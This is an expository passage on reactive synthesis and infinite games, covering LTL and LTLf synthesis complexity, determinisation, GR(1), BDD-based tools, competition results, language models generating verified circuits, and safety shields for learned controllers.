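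Even approximating the value of a weighted timed game is undecidable in general. *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games* (Vialard and Ouaknine, 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates it to any accuracy when plays have a time limit. The algorithm computes the best total that Reach can guarantee within k moves for increasing k, and the paper proves a bound on how quickly these totals approach the true value. The running time is at most fourfold exponential.

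### Proving a win without computing the winning region

For games with arbitrary real-valued variables, no algorithm can always decide the winner, even if one of the players never has a choice. An algorithm can still search for a proof that Reach wins. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, use a ranking certificate, which is a function f that assigns a number to every state of the game and satisfies three conditions:

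- f is at least 0 at the start.
- If f is at least 0 at one of Reach's states outside the target, some move leads to a state where f is lower by at least 1 but not negative.
- If f is at least 0 at one of Avoid's states outside the target, every move does so.

Reach gets to the target by always making such a move, since f cannot fall forever without becoming negative. The ranks from the attractor algorithm satisfy these conditions. But a certificate may overestimate the number of moves left, so a simple formula may work even when the exact ranks are complicated. To find a certificate, the algorithm assumes that f and Reach's strategy are polynomials of some chosen degree and passes the conditions on their coefficients to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the winner remains unknown.

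The Cinderella game is a standard test. Five buckets stand in a circle. In each round the stepmother pours in one litre of water, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother plays Reach and wins if a bucket overflows. She can force this if the buckets hold less than two litres each. Each time, she pours so that two buckets that are not neighbours are equally full. Cinderella can empty only one of them, so the other holds ½ litre after the first round, then ¾, ⅞ and 15/16 after the next three. If the buckets hold 1.9 litres, pouring the next whole litre into that bucket makes it overflow.

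Chatterjee and colleagues' program found a winning strategy for every capacity below two litres at once, in 0.9 seconds. Two earlier solvers did not finish within five minutes for a capacity of 2 − 10^(−10) litres.

If Avoid has only finitely many choices at each state, a certificate exists whenever Reach can win, though it need not be a polynomial. If Avoid has infinitely many choices, there may be no certificate even when Reach can win. In the earlier example of an Avoid vertex that leads to chains of every length, Reach always wins, but no finite value of f at the start is large enough.

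## What does it cost to start from a temporal-logic specification?

So far, each problem has included the arena, given as a list of vertices, a set of rules, or a system with a stack or clocks. An engineer who wants a controller often has only a list of requirements, and the algorithm must build the arena from them. In the worst case, this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the requirements.

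### Requirements as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then |

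The formula G(request → F grant) requires every request to eventually get a grant. For the robot at the door, (go → open) U (go ∧ open) requires the robot to eventually get through without colliding first. The formula G F charged requires a battery to be full infinitely often.

LTL describes infinite runs. LTLf uses the same operators for finite runs, which suits tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel. Some formulas mean something different on finite runs. For example, G F charged holds exactly when the battery is full at the last step, because there is no later step at which it could be full. X p is false at the last step for any p, so the formula ¬X true, abbreviated "last", holds only at that step.

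A specification also divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. For an LTLf formula, the controller must ensure that at some point the run so far satisfies the formula, and may then stop.

### From an LTLf formula to a program

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, gave the standard method in 2015:

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite runs satisfying it.
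2. Turn this into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each combination of inputs and outputs.
3. Treat the deterministic automaton as an arena whose target is the set of accepting states, and compute the attractor.
4. Read the program off the winning strategy.

Take the robot that sees the door before it moves, with the assumption that the door never stays closed for three steps in a row. The specification is satisfied if the environment breaks the assumption or the robot gets through:

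```
F(closed ∧ X(closed ∧ X closed))  ∨  ((go → open) U (go ∧ open))
```

A state of the nondeterministic automaton is a set of requirements that the rest of the run must meet. For the formula F p, for example, the automaton can either require p now or require F p at the next step. Here it has such a choice whenever the door is closed, because the current step may or may not be the first of three closed steps.

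The deterministic automaton has seven states. Three count consecutive closed steps (0, 1 or 2) before any collision, three do the same after a collision, and one is accepting. This is the robot arena drawn by hand earlier, except that a third closed step now leads to the accepting state and the collided position has become three states. The attractor computation again adds the collision-free states with counts 2, 1 and 0, in that order. It never adds the states after a collision, because the environment can open the door at every step.

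In this game a state joins the attractor if, for every input, some output leads to a state already in it. In De Giacomo and Vardi's version, the controller chooses its output before seeing the input, so a single output must work for every input. In both versions, the finished program tracks the automaton's state and looks up an output that leads to a lower rank. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) still describes this reduction as the classic solution.

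### Why the automaton must be deterministic

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. A game cannot leave these choices open, because the right one may depend on inputs that have not yet arrived.

Suppose an automaton starts by choosing between two states, A and B. From A it accepts if the door is open at the next step, and from B it accepts if the door is closed. It accepts every run, but in a game the environment can set the door the other way after the choice is made and win, whichever player makes the choice.

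The subset construction, which also produced the belief sets in games of partial observation, removes the nondeterministic choices by tracking every state they could lead to. Each state of the new automaton is a set of old states, and is accepting if at least one of those old states is. In the example, the new automaton moves to {A, B} and accepts regardless of what the door does.

### Where the two exponentials come from

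A formula with n subformulas has up to 2^n sets of requirements, so the nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The subset construction can cause a second exponential increase, because a nondeterministic automaton with N states has 2^N sets of states.

The standard example for the subset construction is the set of strings of 0s and 1s whose n-th letter from the end is 1. A nondeterministic automaton needs only n + 1 states. It stays in its first state until it chooses some 1 as the n-th letter from the end, then counts the letters after it.

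A deterministic automaton that checks the n-th letter from the end needs 2^n states, or 1,024 for n = 10. If two ten-letter strings differ in their i-th letter, adding the same i − 1 letters to the end of both makes that letter the tenth from the end. The automaton must then accept one string and reject the other, so it must have been in different states after the original ten letters. Each of the 1,024 ten-letter strings therefore needs its own state, and 1,024 states are enough to remember the last ten letters.

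The LTLf formula for this property is F(one ∧ X…X last), with n − 1 copies of X. It has a small nondeterministic automaton, so the whole translation causes only a single exponential blowup.

A gate controller gives an example of the doubly exponential blowup. The controller reads a ten-bit badge number from each visitor. At the end of the day, an inspector enters a ten-bit number, and the controller must answer whether that badge came through. The formula for "yes" states that some badge matches the inspector's number in the first bit, the second bit, and so on. For n-bit numbers, the formula's length grows roughly as n².

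A nondeterministic automaton can choose one badge, store its ten bits and compare them at the end, which takes a few thousand states. A deterministic automaton must record which of the 1,024 possible numbers it has seen, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^1,024 (about 10^308) possible sets.

The controller itself needs 2^1,024 states. If it had fewer, two different sets of visitors would lead to the same state. The inspector could then enter a number that belongs to only one of the sets, and the controller would give the same answer in both cases, so one answer would be wrong. A programmer could store the current state in 1,024 bits, as a 128-byte array, but the method above has to list all the states one by one.

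### Why synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete

The four steps take doubly exponential time in total, since the attractor computation is linear in the size of the deterministic automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-hard, so it is 2EXPTIME-complete. No algorithm solves it in exponential time, by the time hierarchy theorem.

The hardness proof reduces from alternating Turing machines with exponentially many tape cells, which solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. In one version of the reduction, similar to the proof for pushdown games, the controller writes the machine's configurations one cell at a time, giving each cell's address in binary. The controller chooses the machine's next step at existential states, and the environment chooses it through its inputs at universal states.

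After any configuration, the environment may challenge the controller by entering the address of a cell. The formula compares the symbol at this address with the three neighbouring symbols in the previous configuration. With 60 address bits, the two places are about 10^18 letters apart, but finding them only requires comparing 60 bits. Because any cell may be challenged, the controller must again write every symbol correctly, so it can win exactly when the machine accepts. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) outlines a version of the proof for LTL that uses "or" in the formula to imitate the existential choices.

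*Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) argued for the bound in its title, which contradicts the 2EXPTIME-hardness result because EXPTIME is strictly contained in 2EXPTIME. Later work, such as *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), describes the problem as 2EXPTIME-complete.

Sometimes the subset construction is unnecessary. In non-deterministic planning, the rules for actions already determine the next state from the current state, the action and its effect, and the goal F p needs only a tiny deterministic automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi's method then takes only exponential time, which matches the EXPTIME-completeness of planning.

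### Infinite runs need parity games

*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) and Rosner's related work established that LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) traced one exponential to the translation into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to determinisation, as with LTLf. But determinisation is much harder for infinite runs.

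An LTLf controller can stop as soon as the run satisfies the formula, so its goal is to reach an accepting state. On infinite runs, no finite part of the run determines whether G(request → F grant) holds, because another request may still come. Infinite runs are usually handled with a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if some sequence of choices visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The subset construction fails for nondeterministic Büchi automata, and some of them have no deterministic Büchi equivalent. One example is an automaton for F G open, which requires that the door eventually stays open forever. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the moment from which the door stays open. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton also recognised this property, and consider an input in which the door stays open until the automaton visits an accepting state, closes for one step, and then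 repeats this pattern forever. Each wait for an accepting state ends, because the automaton must accept if the door stays open from that point on. The automaton therefore visits accepting states infinitely often and accepts the input, although the door closes infinitely often.

A deterministic parity automaton can check whether a door eventually stays open. It needs two states, one with priority 0 for an open door and one with priority 1 for a closed door. The largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even exactly when the door eventually stays open. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton, so LTL synthesis can be reduced to solving a parity game.

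Shmuel Safra found a practical way to determinise Büchi automata in 1988, using trees of state sets instead of single sets. Nir Piterman's improved version turns an automaton with N states into a deterministic one with at most 2·N^N·N! states. For N = 10, this bound is about 7 × 10^16, while the subset construction for automata on finite words gives at most 1,024 states.

An LTL formula of length n gives a parity game with 2^(2^O(n)) positions and 2^O(n) priorities. Even the older algorithms, whose exponent grows with the number of priorities, solve this game in doubly exponential time, because (2^(2^O(n)))^(2^O(n)) is 2^(2^O(n)). Faster algorithms for parity games therefore leave the complexity of LTL synthesis unchanged.

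### Counting instead of determinising

Bounded synthesis avoids Safra's construction. It starts with a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the negated formula, which accepts the executions that violate the specification. A controller is correct if, for every input sequence, no run of this automaton on the resulting execution visits accepting states infinitely often.

If the automaton has N states and a correct controller has M, no sequence of the automaton's choices can visit accepting states more than M·N times. A sequence with more visits would return to the same accepting state with the controller in the same state, and the environment could repeat that loop forever. We can therefore fix a number k and allow at most k visits. For each automaton state, the game records whether any sequence of choices is currently there and, if so, the largest number of visits along any such sequence. The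 controller loses as soon as one of these numbers exceeds k.

This is a safety game with at most (k + 2)^N safe positions, so one attractor computation solves it. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the method with an arbiter for two clients, which must never grant both at once and must eventually grant each request. With k = 1, no request may wait more than one step. The controller grants client 2 by default, switches to client 1 when that client sends a request, and then returns to client 2.

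If the controller loses for some k, we try a larger one. To prove this way that no controller exists, we would have to raise k to a value doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But LTL games are determined, so we can search for a winning strategy for the environment at the same time, and that strategy may be small.

### GR(1)

Restricting the specification can also reduce the computation needed. If p is a condition on the current position, the simplest formulas need no translation. G p gives a safety game, F p a reachability game, G F p a Büchi game, and F G p a game in which the opponent has a Büchi objective.

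Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study a larger class called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. The specification has rules for the initial state, rules for each step, and a condition of the form

```
(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pm)  →  (G F q1 ∧ … ∧ G F qn)
```

Each p is an assumption about the environment, and each q is a guarantee by the controller. The controller works toward q1, then q2 and so on, and returns to q1 after qn. From any winning position, it can either make progress toward the current guarantee or keep the play forever in positions where some assumption is false. An algorithm with three nested fixed points computes the winning positions, and the controller only needs to store which guarantee is next.

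The number of predecessor computations the algorithm needs is proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states. This bound is polynomial in N, but each assignment to the variables is a separate state, so v Boolean variables give N = 2^v.

For example, a specification for a lift controller has two variables per floor, one for the button and one that records whether the lift is there. A button stays on until the lift arrives, and the lift moves at most one floor per step. Each floor has a guarantee that, infinitely often, its button is off or the lift is there. One more guarantee makes the lift return to the first floor when nobody needs it. With ten floors, there are 20 variables, 11 guarantees and about a million states, so the bound is on the order of 10^13 predecessor computations. With twenty floors, N is about 10^12 and N² is about 10^24.

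GR(1) synthesis takes exponential time in the length of the specification, compared with doubly exponential time for LTL. No algorithm for GR(1) can do better in the worst case, because the step rules can describe any succinct safety game, and solving those games takes exponential time.

With GR(1), the user must also encode any property that depends on the past as a deterministic automaton, by adding variables and step rules. For example, a log of ten-bit badge numbers needs 1,024 extra variables to record which numbers have come through. Many hardware requirements need only small automata, and Bloem and colleagues used GR(1) to synthesise an arbiter for an industrial bus, which connects the parts of a chip. But GR(1) cannot express every combination of "if this happens infinitely often, so does that".

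GR(1) also treats assumptions more strictly than a plain implication does. The controller must follow its step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own. Under a plain implication, the controller could break a rule first and still be correct if the environment broke one later.

### Fragments of LTL

Rajeev Alur and Salvatore La Torre (2001) studied games on an explicit arena with a formula as the winning condition, and measured how the complexity falls when the formula uses fewer operators. The complexity depends on both the size of the deterministic automaton and the length d of the longest path through it that repeats no state. They showed that a Büchi game with n vertices can be solved with memory proportional to d·log n.

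| Operators allowed | Deterministic automaton | Longest path without repetition | Solving the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, "and" | exponential | linear | PSPACE-complete |
| F, X, "and" | exponential | exponential | EXPTIME-complete |
| F, X, "and", "or" | doubly exponential | exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |
| all of LTL | doubly exponential | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The formula F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pk, for example, describes a generalised reachability game. Its automaton has 2^k states, one for each set of visited targets, but any path visits at most k + 1 of them, which is why polynomial space is enough to solve these games.

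Another restriction is to let formulas refer only to the past. Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) has the operators "yesterday" and "since", and we evaluate a formula at the last step of a finite run. A program can update the truth value of every subformula from the previous values and the current letter. For n subformulas this takes n bits, which gives a deterministic automaton with at most 2^n states, without a separate determinization step. Synthesis from PPLTL specifications is EXPTIME-complete.

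PPLTL and LTLf can express the same properties of finite runs, but some properties need exponentially longer formulas in PPLTL, and others need them in LTLf. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) points out that longer formulas therefore don't explain why synthesis from PPLTL has lower complexity.

### Using finite runs to describe infinite ones

LTLf cannot express the assumption that a closed door always eventually reopens, because only an infinite run can violate it. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) therefore combines an LTLf goal with assumptions about infinite runs. Synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete with these assumptions.

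Aminof and colleagues went further and extended LTLf to infinite runs in general. Their logic LTLf+ puts one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula φ, which then applies to the finite beginnings of an infinite run:

| Formula | φ must hold for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∀φ | every beginning | the robot never collides |
| ∃φ | at least one beginning | the robot delivers the parcel |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many beginnings | the battery is full again and again |
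| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many beginnings | the door eventually stays open |

For the battery, φ is F(charged ∧ last), which holds for every finite prefix that ends with a full battery. Combining such formulas with "and", "or" and "not" gives the full expressive power of LTL.

The synthesis algorithm applies the subset construction to each LTLf formula separately and runs the resulting automata side by side. The winning condition depends only on which automata visit marked states infinitely often. Keeping a list of the automata, ordered by how recently each visited a marked state, turns this into a parity condition. Automata that visit marked states only finitely often eventually stay at the end of the list. With k automata, the arena grows by a factor of k!·k, which is 600 for k = 5, and the game has at most 2k priorities.

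Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+ and EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+, the corresponding extension of PPLTL. Some other tasks are harder for LTLf+ than for LTL. For example, checking whether a given system satisfies a formula is EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+ and PSPACE-complete for LTL.

The game is simpler if the specification uses only ∀ and ∃. Once a run breaks a ∀ requirement or fulfils an ∃ requirement, that status is permanent. The statuses therefore stop changing after finitely many steps, and repeated attractor computations find the winner. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) deals with this class. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) uses the same fact to split games for the full logics into smaller ones.

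Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL property has an LTLf+ formula, but gave no direct translation. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*. Their translation starts from Esparza, Rubio and Sickert's normal form for LTL, which is based on what happens infinitely often in a run.

Take the formula F G(a ∨ F b), in which "always" and "eventually" are nested. If b holds infinitely often, F b is true at every step, so the whole formula is true. Otherwise F b is false from some step on, and the formula is true only if a eventually holds forever. The formula is therefore equivalent to G F b ∨ F G a, which in LTLf+ is

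```
∀∃ F(b ∧ last)  ∨  ∃∀ F(a ∧ last)
```

A longer formula may have exponentially many such cases, so the normal form can be exponentially long, but translating it into LTLf+ takes only linear time. The deterministic automaton still has 2^(2^O(n)) states, because it is the product of exponentially many automata of doubly exponential size and the same calculation applies as for parity games. The advantage of this translation is that each component is an automaton on finite runs, which an algorithm can shrink to its unique smallest form before the game begins.

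## How well do synthesis tools work in practice?

LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but tools solve most benchmark specifications. In the LTL track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition (SYNTCOMP), the winning tool solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications, according to *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026). Tools achieve this mainly by avoiding listing the arena vertex by vertex.

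### Sets of vertices as diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of assignments to Boolean variables. Each node tests one variable, and each of its two possible values leads either to another node or to the verdict "in the set" or "not in the set". Every path tests variables in the same order. The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits tests whose result makes no difference. With sixty variables, the condition "variable 1 is true" describes 2^59 assignments but needs only one test node. The condition "an even number of variables are true" describes just as many and needs 119, one for the first variable and two for each later one, because the diagram only has to distinguish an even count so far from an odd one.

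Bloem and colleagues explain that the attractor computation needs only set operations and the controllable predecessor, both of which a BDD library supplies. To find the predecessors of a set X, the program combines the diagram for X with the diagram for the edge formula Move(x, x′). It then eliminates the variables x′ one by one, joining the cases where each variable is true and false. It joins them with "or" at Reach's vertices, because one good successor is enough, and with "and" at Avoid's vertices. Equal sets have identical diagrams, so the program immediately detects when a round has added nothing.

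Suppose an arena has sixty switches and one variable for whose turn it is, giving about 2.3 × 10^18 vertices. On each turn, Reach may turn one switch on and Avoid may turn one off. The target is every vertex where switch 1 is on. The first round adds all the vertices where it is Reach's turn, so the set becomes "switch 1 is on, or it is Reach's turn". The second round adds everything else, because every move by Avoid hands the turn to Reach. The program solves the game using diagrams that test at most two variables.

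Diagrams can also become very large, and their size often depends on the order of the questions. A diagram that checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs 60 questions if matching digits of the two numbers are next to each other in the order. If all the digits of the first number come before those of the second, it needs more than three million, because each possible value of the first number needs its own branch. Some sets have exponentially large diagrams in every order.

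The computation can also be slow when the diagrams are small. If Reach's only move is to add 1 to a 60-bit counter, and the target is the largest number, every set in the computation consists of all numbers from some k up, so its diagram is small. But the attractor grows by only one vertex per round, so the computation takes about 10^18 rounds.

### An automaton that is already a game

In synthesis from a formula, the number of letters also grows exponentially with the number of input and output variables. With 20 variables, each state of the deterministic automaton has 1,048,576 possible letters. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and Piterman, 2026) therefore gives each state a decision diagram that tests the current inputs and outputs and ends at the next state. States share the parts of their diagrams that are identical.

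These diagrams are already an arena. The environment owns the questions about inputs, the controller owns the questions about outputs, and answering a question is a move. For the robot at the door, the first question in the diagram of position 0 is whether the door is open, and the second is whether the robot goes. The second question appears once for each state of the door, which gives the vertices "open" and "closed once" from the arena we built by hand. If the robot has to commit first, the question about its move comes first. The tool of Duret-Lutz, Zhu and Piterman solves this reachability game while building the diagrams, and it outperformed the existing tools on their benchmarks.

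Specifications are often long lists of requirements joined by "and", so tools can also save work by building the automaton in pieces. LydiaSyft (Favorito and Zhu, 2023) builds small automata for the parts of an LTLf formula and combines them. It stores the result in BDDs and then computes the attractor backwards from the accepting states.

Combining the automata can still produce a very large game. Ten automata with four states each have up to 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states. Solving a separate game for each requirement first can reduce this number, because if the controller cannot meet one requirement from a state, it cannot meet the whole list from any joint state that includes it. If this removes one state from each automaton, at most 3^10 = 59,049 joint states remain. If the controller cannot meet some requirement even in its separate game, the whole specification is unrealizable and the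 automata need not be combined. Cosy, the tool in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), combines the pieces while solving the game instead of beforehand. It outperformed four leading LTLf tools, including LydiaSyft, on a collection of 3,380 specifications, although 3,200 of these were random formulas.

### Stopping before the automaton is complete

Some translations label each automaton state with a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, G(request → X grant) requires a grant one step after every request, and the initial state is labeled with this formula. After a request, the label becomes "grant, and G(request → X grant)". If no grant comes in the next step, the label becomes "false". A program can compute a state's successors from its label alone, so it can build only the states it needs.

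*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes SemML, an LTL synthesis tool that alternates between adding states and checking whether the part of the game built so far already determines the winner. Such a check can count every missing state as a loss for the controller. If the controller still wins, the missing states don't matter. The same test with the roles reversed can show that the environment wins.

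SemML uses a machine-learning model to predict from the labels which moves are likely to win, and explores those moves first. Křetínský and colleagues trained the model only on synthetic specifications. A bad prediction slows the search but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

Partial exploration also works when the controller cannot see every input. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) compares a tool that uses it with the best version of Syft, an older tool, on three families of games. The new tool was on average 127 times faster on a coin game, 126 times faster on a version of Peek with hidden information, and 28 times faster on a game with a moving target.

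None of this helps if every winning strategy needs too many states. The gate controller from the previous section has to remember which badges it has seen, so it needs 2^1,024 states whichever algorithm is used.

### The competition

The annual SYNTCOMP competition started with safety games given as circuits and added LTL specifications in 2016. *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) covers tracks for LTL, LTLf and parity games, but none for safety.

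The winner of the 2025 LTL track, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 specifications, and an earlier version of SemML solved 1,295. According to Křetínský and colleagues, ltlsynt had not changed since 2024, and SemML lost because new benchmarks triggered a crash that was easy to fix. Schmitt and colleagues report limits of 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification, but Křetínský and colleagues report a time limit of 30 minutes.

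Křetínský and colleagues reran the tools on the 2025 benchmarks with a 30-minute limit. They also ran Strix, which won the LTL tracks every year from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. The table shows how often each tool decided whether a controller exists, and how often it also produced a circuit or correctly reported that none exists.

| Tool | Decided, out of 1,585 | Circuit task solved | Average size score |
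|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

All the tools solved the same 924 benchmarks in under ten seconds, and none solved another 128, so a lead of a few dozen on the remaining 530 or so is substantial. On benchmarks that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt.

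Other tools use these solvers as components. For example, *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) synthesises controllers for systems with integer variables, which have infinitely many states. It replaces the integers with finitely many true-or-false facts and passes the resulting problem to an LTL solver. Suppose the controller can lower x by 1 and has to bring it to 0, and the only fact is "x is positive". In the simplified game, the environment can keep this fact true forever, however often the controller lowers x. This is impossible for an integer, so the simplified problem needs another fact, such as that x cannot fall forever and stay positive. Finding such facts this way requires the environment's winning strategy as well as the verdict "unrealizable", and SemML 2.0 supplies that strategy.

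### The size of the circuits

In the table, a circuit scores 2 points for size if it is as small as the smallest that any of the four tools found, and 1 point if it is ten times as large. An average of 1.82 corresponds to circuits about 1.5 times the size of the smallest, and an average of 1.28 to circuits about five times the size. Each average covers only the circuits that the tool built, and the scores don't measure how these circuits compare with ones designed by engineers.

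The best-known comparison between synthesised and hand-written circuits uses an arbiter for AMBA, a family of standards from the chip designer ARM for connecting the parts of a chip. When several components, called masters, request the bus, the arbiter decides which of them may use it next. In 2007 Roderick Bloem and five coauthors synthesised this arbiter from a GR(1) specification, making it one of the first industrial designs to be synthesised automatically. The generated circuits were correct but much larger than a hand-written arbiter, and the gap widened with the number of masters because the hand-written circuit barely grew.

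One reason is that a winning region usually leaves the controller several good outputs in each position. An engineer picks outputs that follow a regular pattern, which gives a small circuit. A program that chooses the output for each position separately gets a correct but irregular table. SemML 2.0 therefore keeps all the permitted outputs at first and looks for groups of states that could behave alike. It merges them using a solver for logical formulas, and only then chooses one output for each case.

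### What the benchmarks tell us about the worst case

The 2EXPTIME lower bound concerns the hardest specifications of each length, so a tool can solve 80 or 90 per cent of a collection without contradicting it. A timeout does not confirm the bound either, because another method may solve the same specification in a second.

Synthesis tools do well partly because practical specifications are often simple. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) found that at least 262 of the competition's 959 distinct LTL specifications are obligations. These combine requirements that something never happens with requirements that something eventually happens. Their automata are almost as easy to build and shrink as automata on finite runs, and building them avoids the hard determinisation step for infinite runs. In a well-known list of 55 specification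 patterns, 40 are obligations.

Families of specifications that differ only in size show more about how tools scale than the totals do. One family describes a completion detector, which signals once every client has reported finishing, then starts again. With 27 clients, an automaton must distinguish 2^27 (about 134 million) sets of clients that have reported, although the circuit needs only 27 bits of memory and some simple logic. Schmitt and colleagues took 57 such families at the largest size in the competition's collection, and the best conventional tools solved only 19.

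### Language models that write circuits

Schmitt and colleagues give the specification directly to a large language model, without building an automaton or a game. The model writes either a circuit in the hardware language Verilog or a strategy for the environment, meant to show that no circuit exists. A model checker, a program that checks every possible execution, then either proves the answer correct or returns an execution in which it fails. The language model uses this counterexample to try again. Checking a given system against an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is much easier than finding the system.

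On the 1,586 competition specifications, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections, 170 more than the competition's winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1,193 to 1,355. When it had to answer without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. GPT-5 did much worse in an earlier test, reported in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026), where it solved 229. Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference to that test's smaller reasoning budget, lack of counterexamples, restriction to realizable specifications and requirement that circuits be built from individual gates.

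The comparison with conventional tools is not entirely even, because the language models did their reasoning outside the competition's time and memory limits. It is still plausible that they have an advantage on large families, since a model can write "remember which clients have reported" in one line without listing the 134 million sets. The lower bound still applies to a language model with a checker, because that combination is also an algorithm.

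Schmitt and colleagues also asked the models for a single circuit design that works for any number of clients, a problem that is undecidable in general. For 35 to 38 of the 57 families, the models produced designs that passed the checks at every size tested. Passing these checks doesn't prove the designs work at larger sizes.

### Writing the specification

Every method so far assumes a formal specification, which is hard to write. In the AMBA study, Bloem and his coauthors had to turn an English standard into formulas and add what it left implicit. For example, a component that never signals that it is ready would block the bus forever, so the specification has to assume that each component is ready infinitely often. When a specification is unrealizable, the environment's winning strategy helps to find the mistake. For the robot that commits first, the environment wins by reacting to the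 robot's choice, which shows that the order of moves is the problem.

Schmitt and colleagues tested how well a language model can write specifications. They described the 57 families in English and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the descriptions into the competition's specification language. On average over three runs, about 13 translations still had syntax errors after three attempts. A program proved 9 of the others equivalent to the original specification and 9 not equivalent, and ran out of time or memory on the remaining 26. A translation that is not equivalent may still be a fair reading of the English, which can be ambiguous.

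The model then synthesised circuits from its own translations. About 34 of the 57 circuits provably met the translation, but only about 26 of those also provably met the original specification. Writing circuits directly from the English worked slightly better, with about 32 meeting the original specification, compared with 30 when the model translated first. Schmitt and colleagues still recommend the formal step because it gives engineers something to inspect and correct.

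### Shields for learned controllers

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the trained controller avoids bad states. Solving a safety game in advance produces a shield that adds this guarantee. In every position, the shield blocks the actions that could take the play into the attractor of the bad states. The controller chooses freely among the remaining actions, both during and after training.

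When the robot must choose its move before the door does, the shield blocks "go" unless the door has just been closed for two steps in a row, after which it must open. Suppose the door is otherwise open or closed with equal probability at each step. It then takes six steps on average until the door has been closed twice in a row, so a robot that learns to go at that moment delivers its parcel after seven steps on average. Against an adversarial door, the robot would still wait forever. The shield prevents collisions only as long as the door never stays closed for a third step.

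Synthesis can also combine strict requirements with rewards of the kind used in reinforcement learning. In an example from *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022), a robot must collect groceries without hitting the walls or a person, and earns rewards for keeping its distance from the person. There may be no best strategy, because a robot that has to return infinitely often to a place with a negative reward can always gain a little by putting off the next visit. Bansal and colleagues therefore require only that the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, be above a given threshold.

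Earlier methods of this kind required each reward to count for at most half as much as the one before. This discounts later rewards so steeply that the robot may take a quick reward and end up trapped by the person. The new algorithm allows slower discounting by rounding the totals down. Any strategy it returns meets both the strict requirements and the threshold, but it may miss a strategy that only just reaches the threshold.
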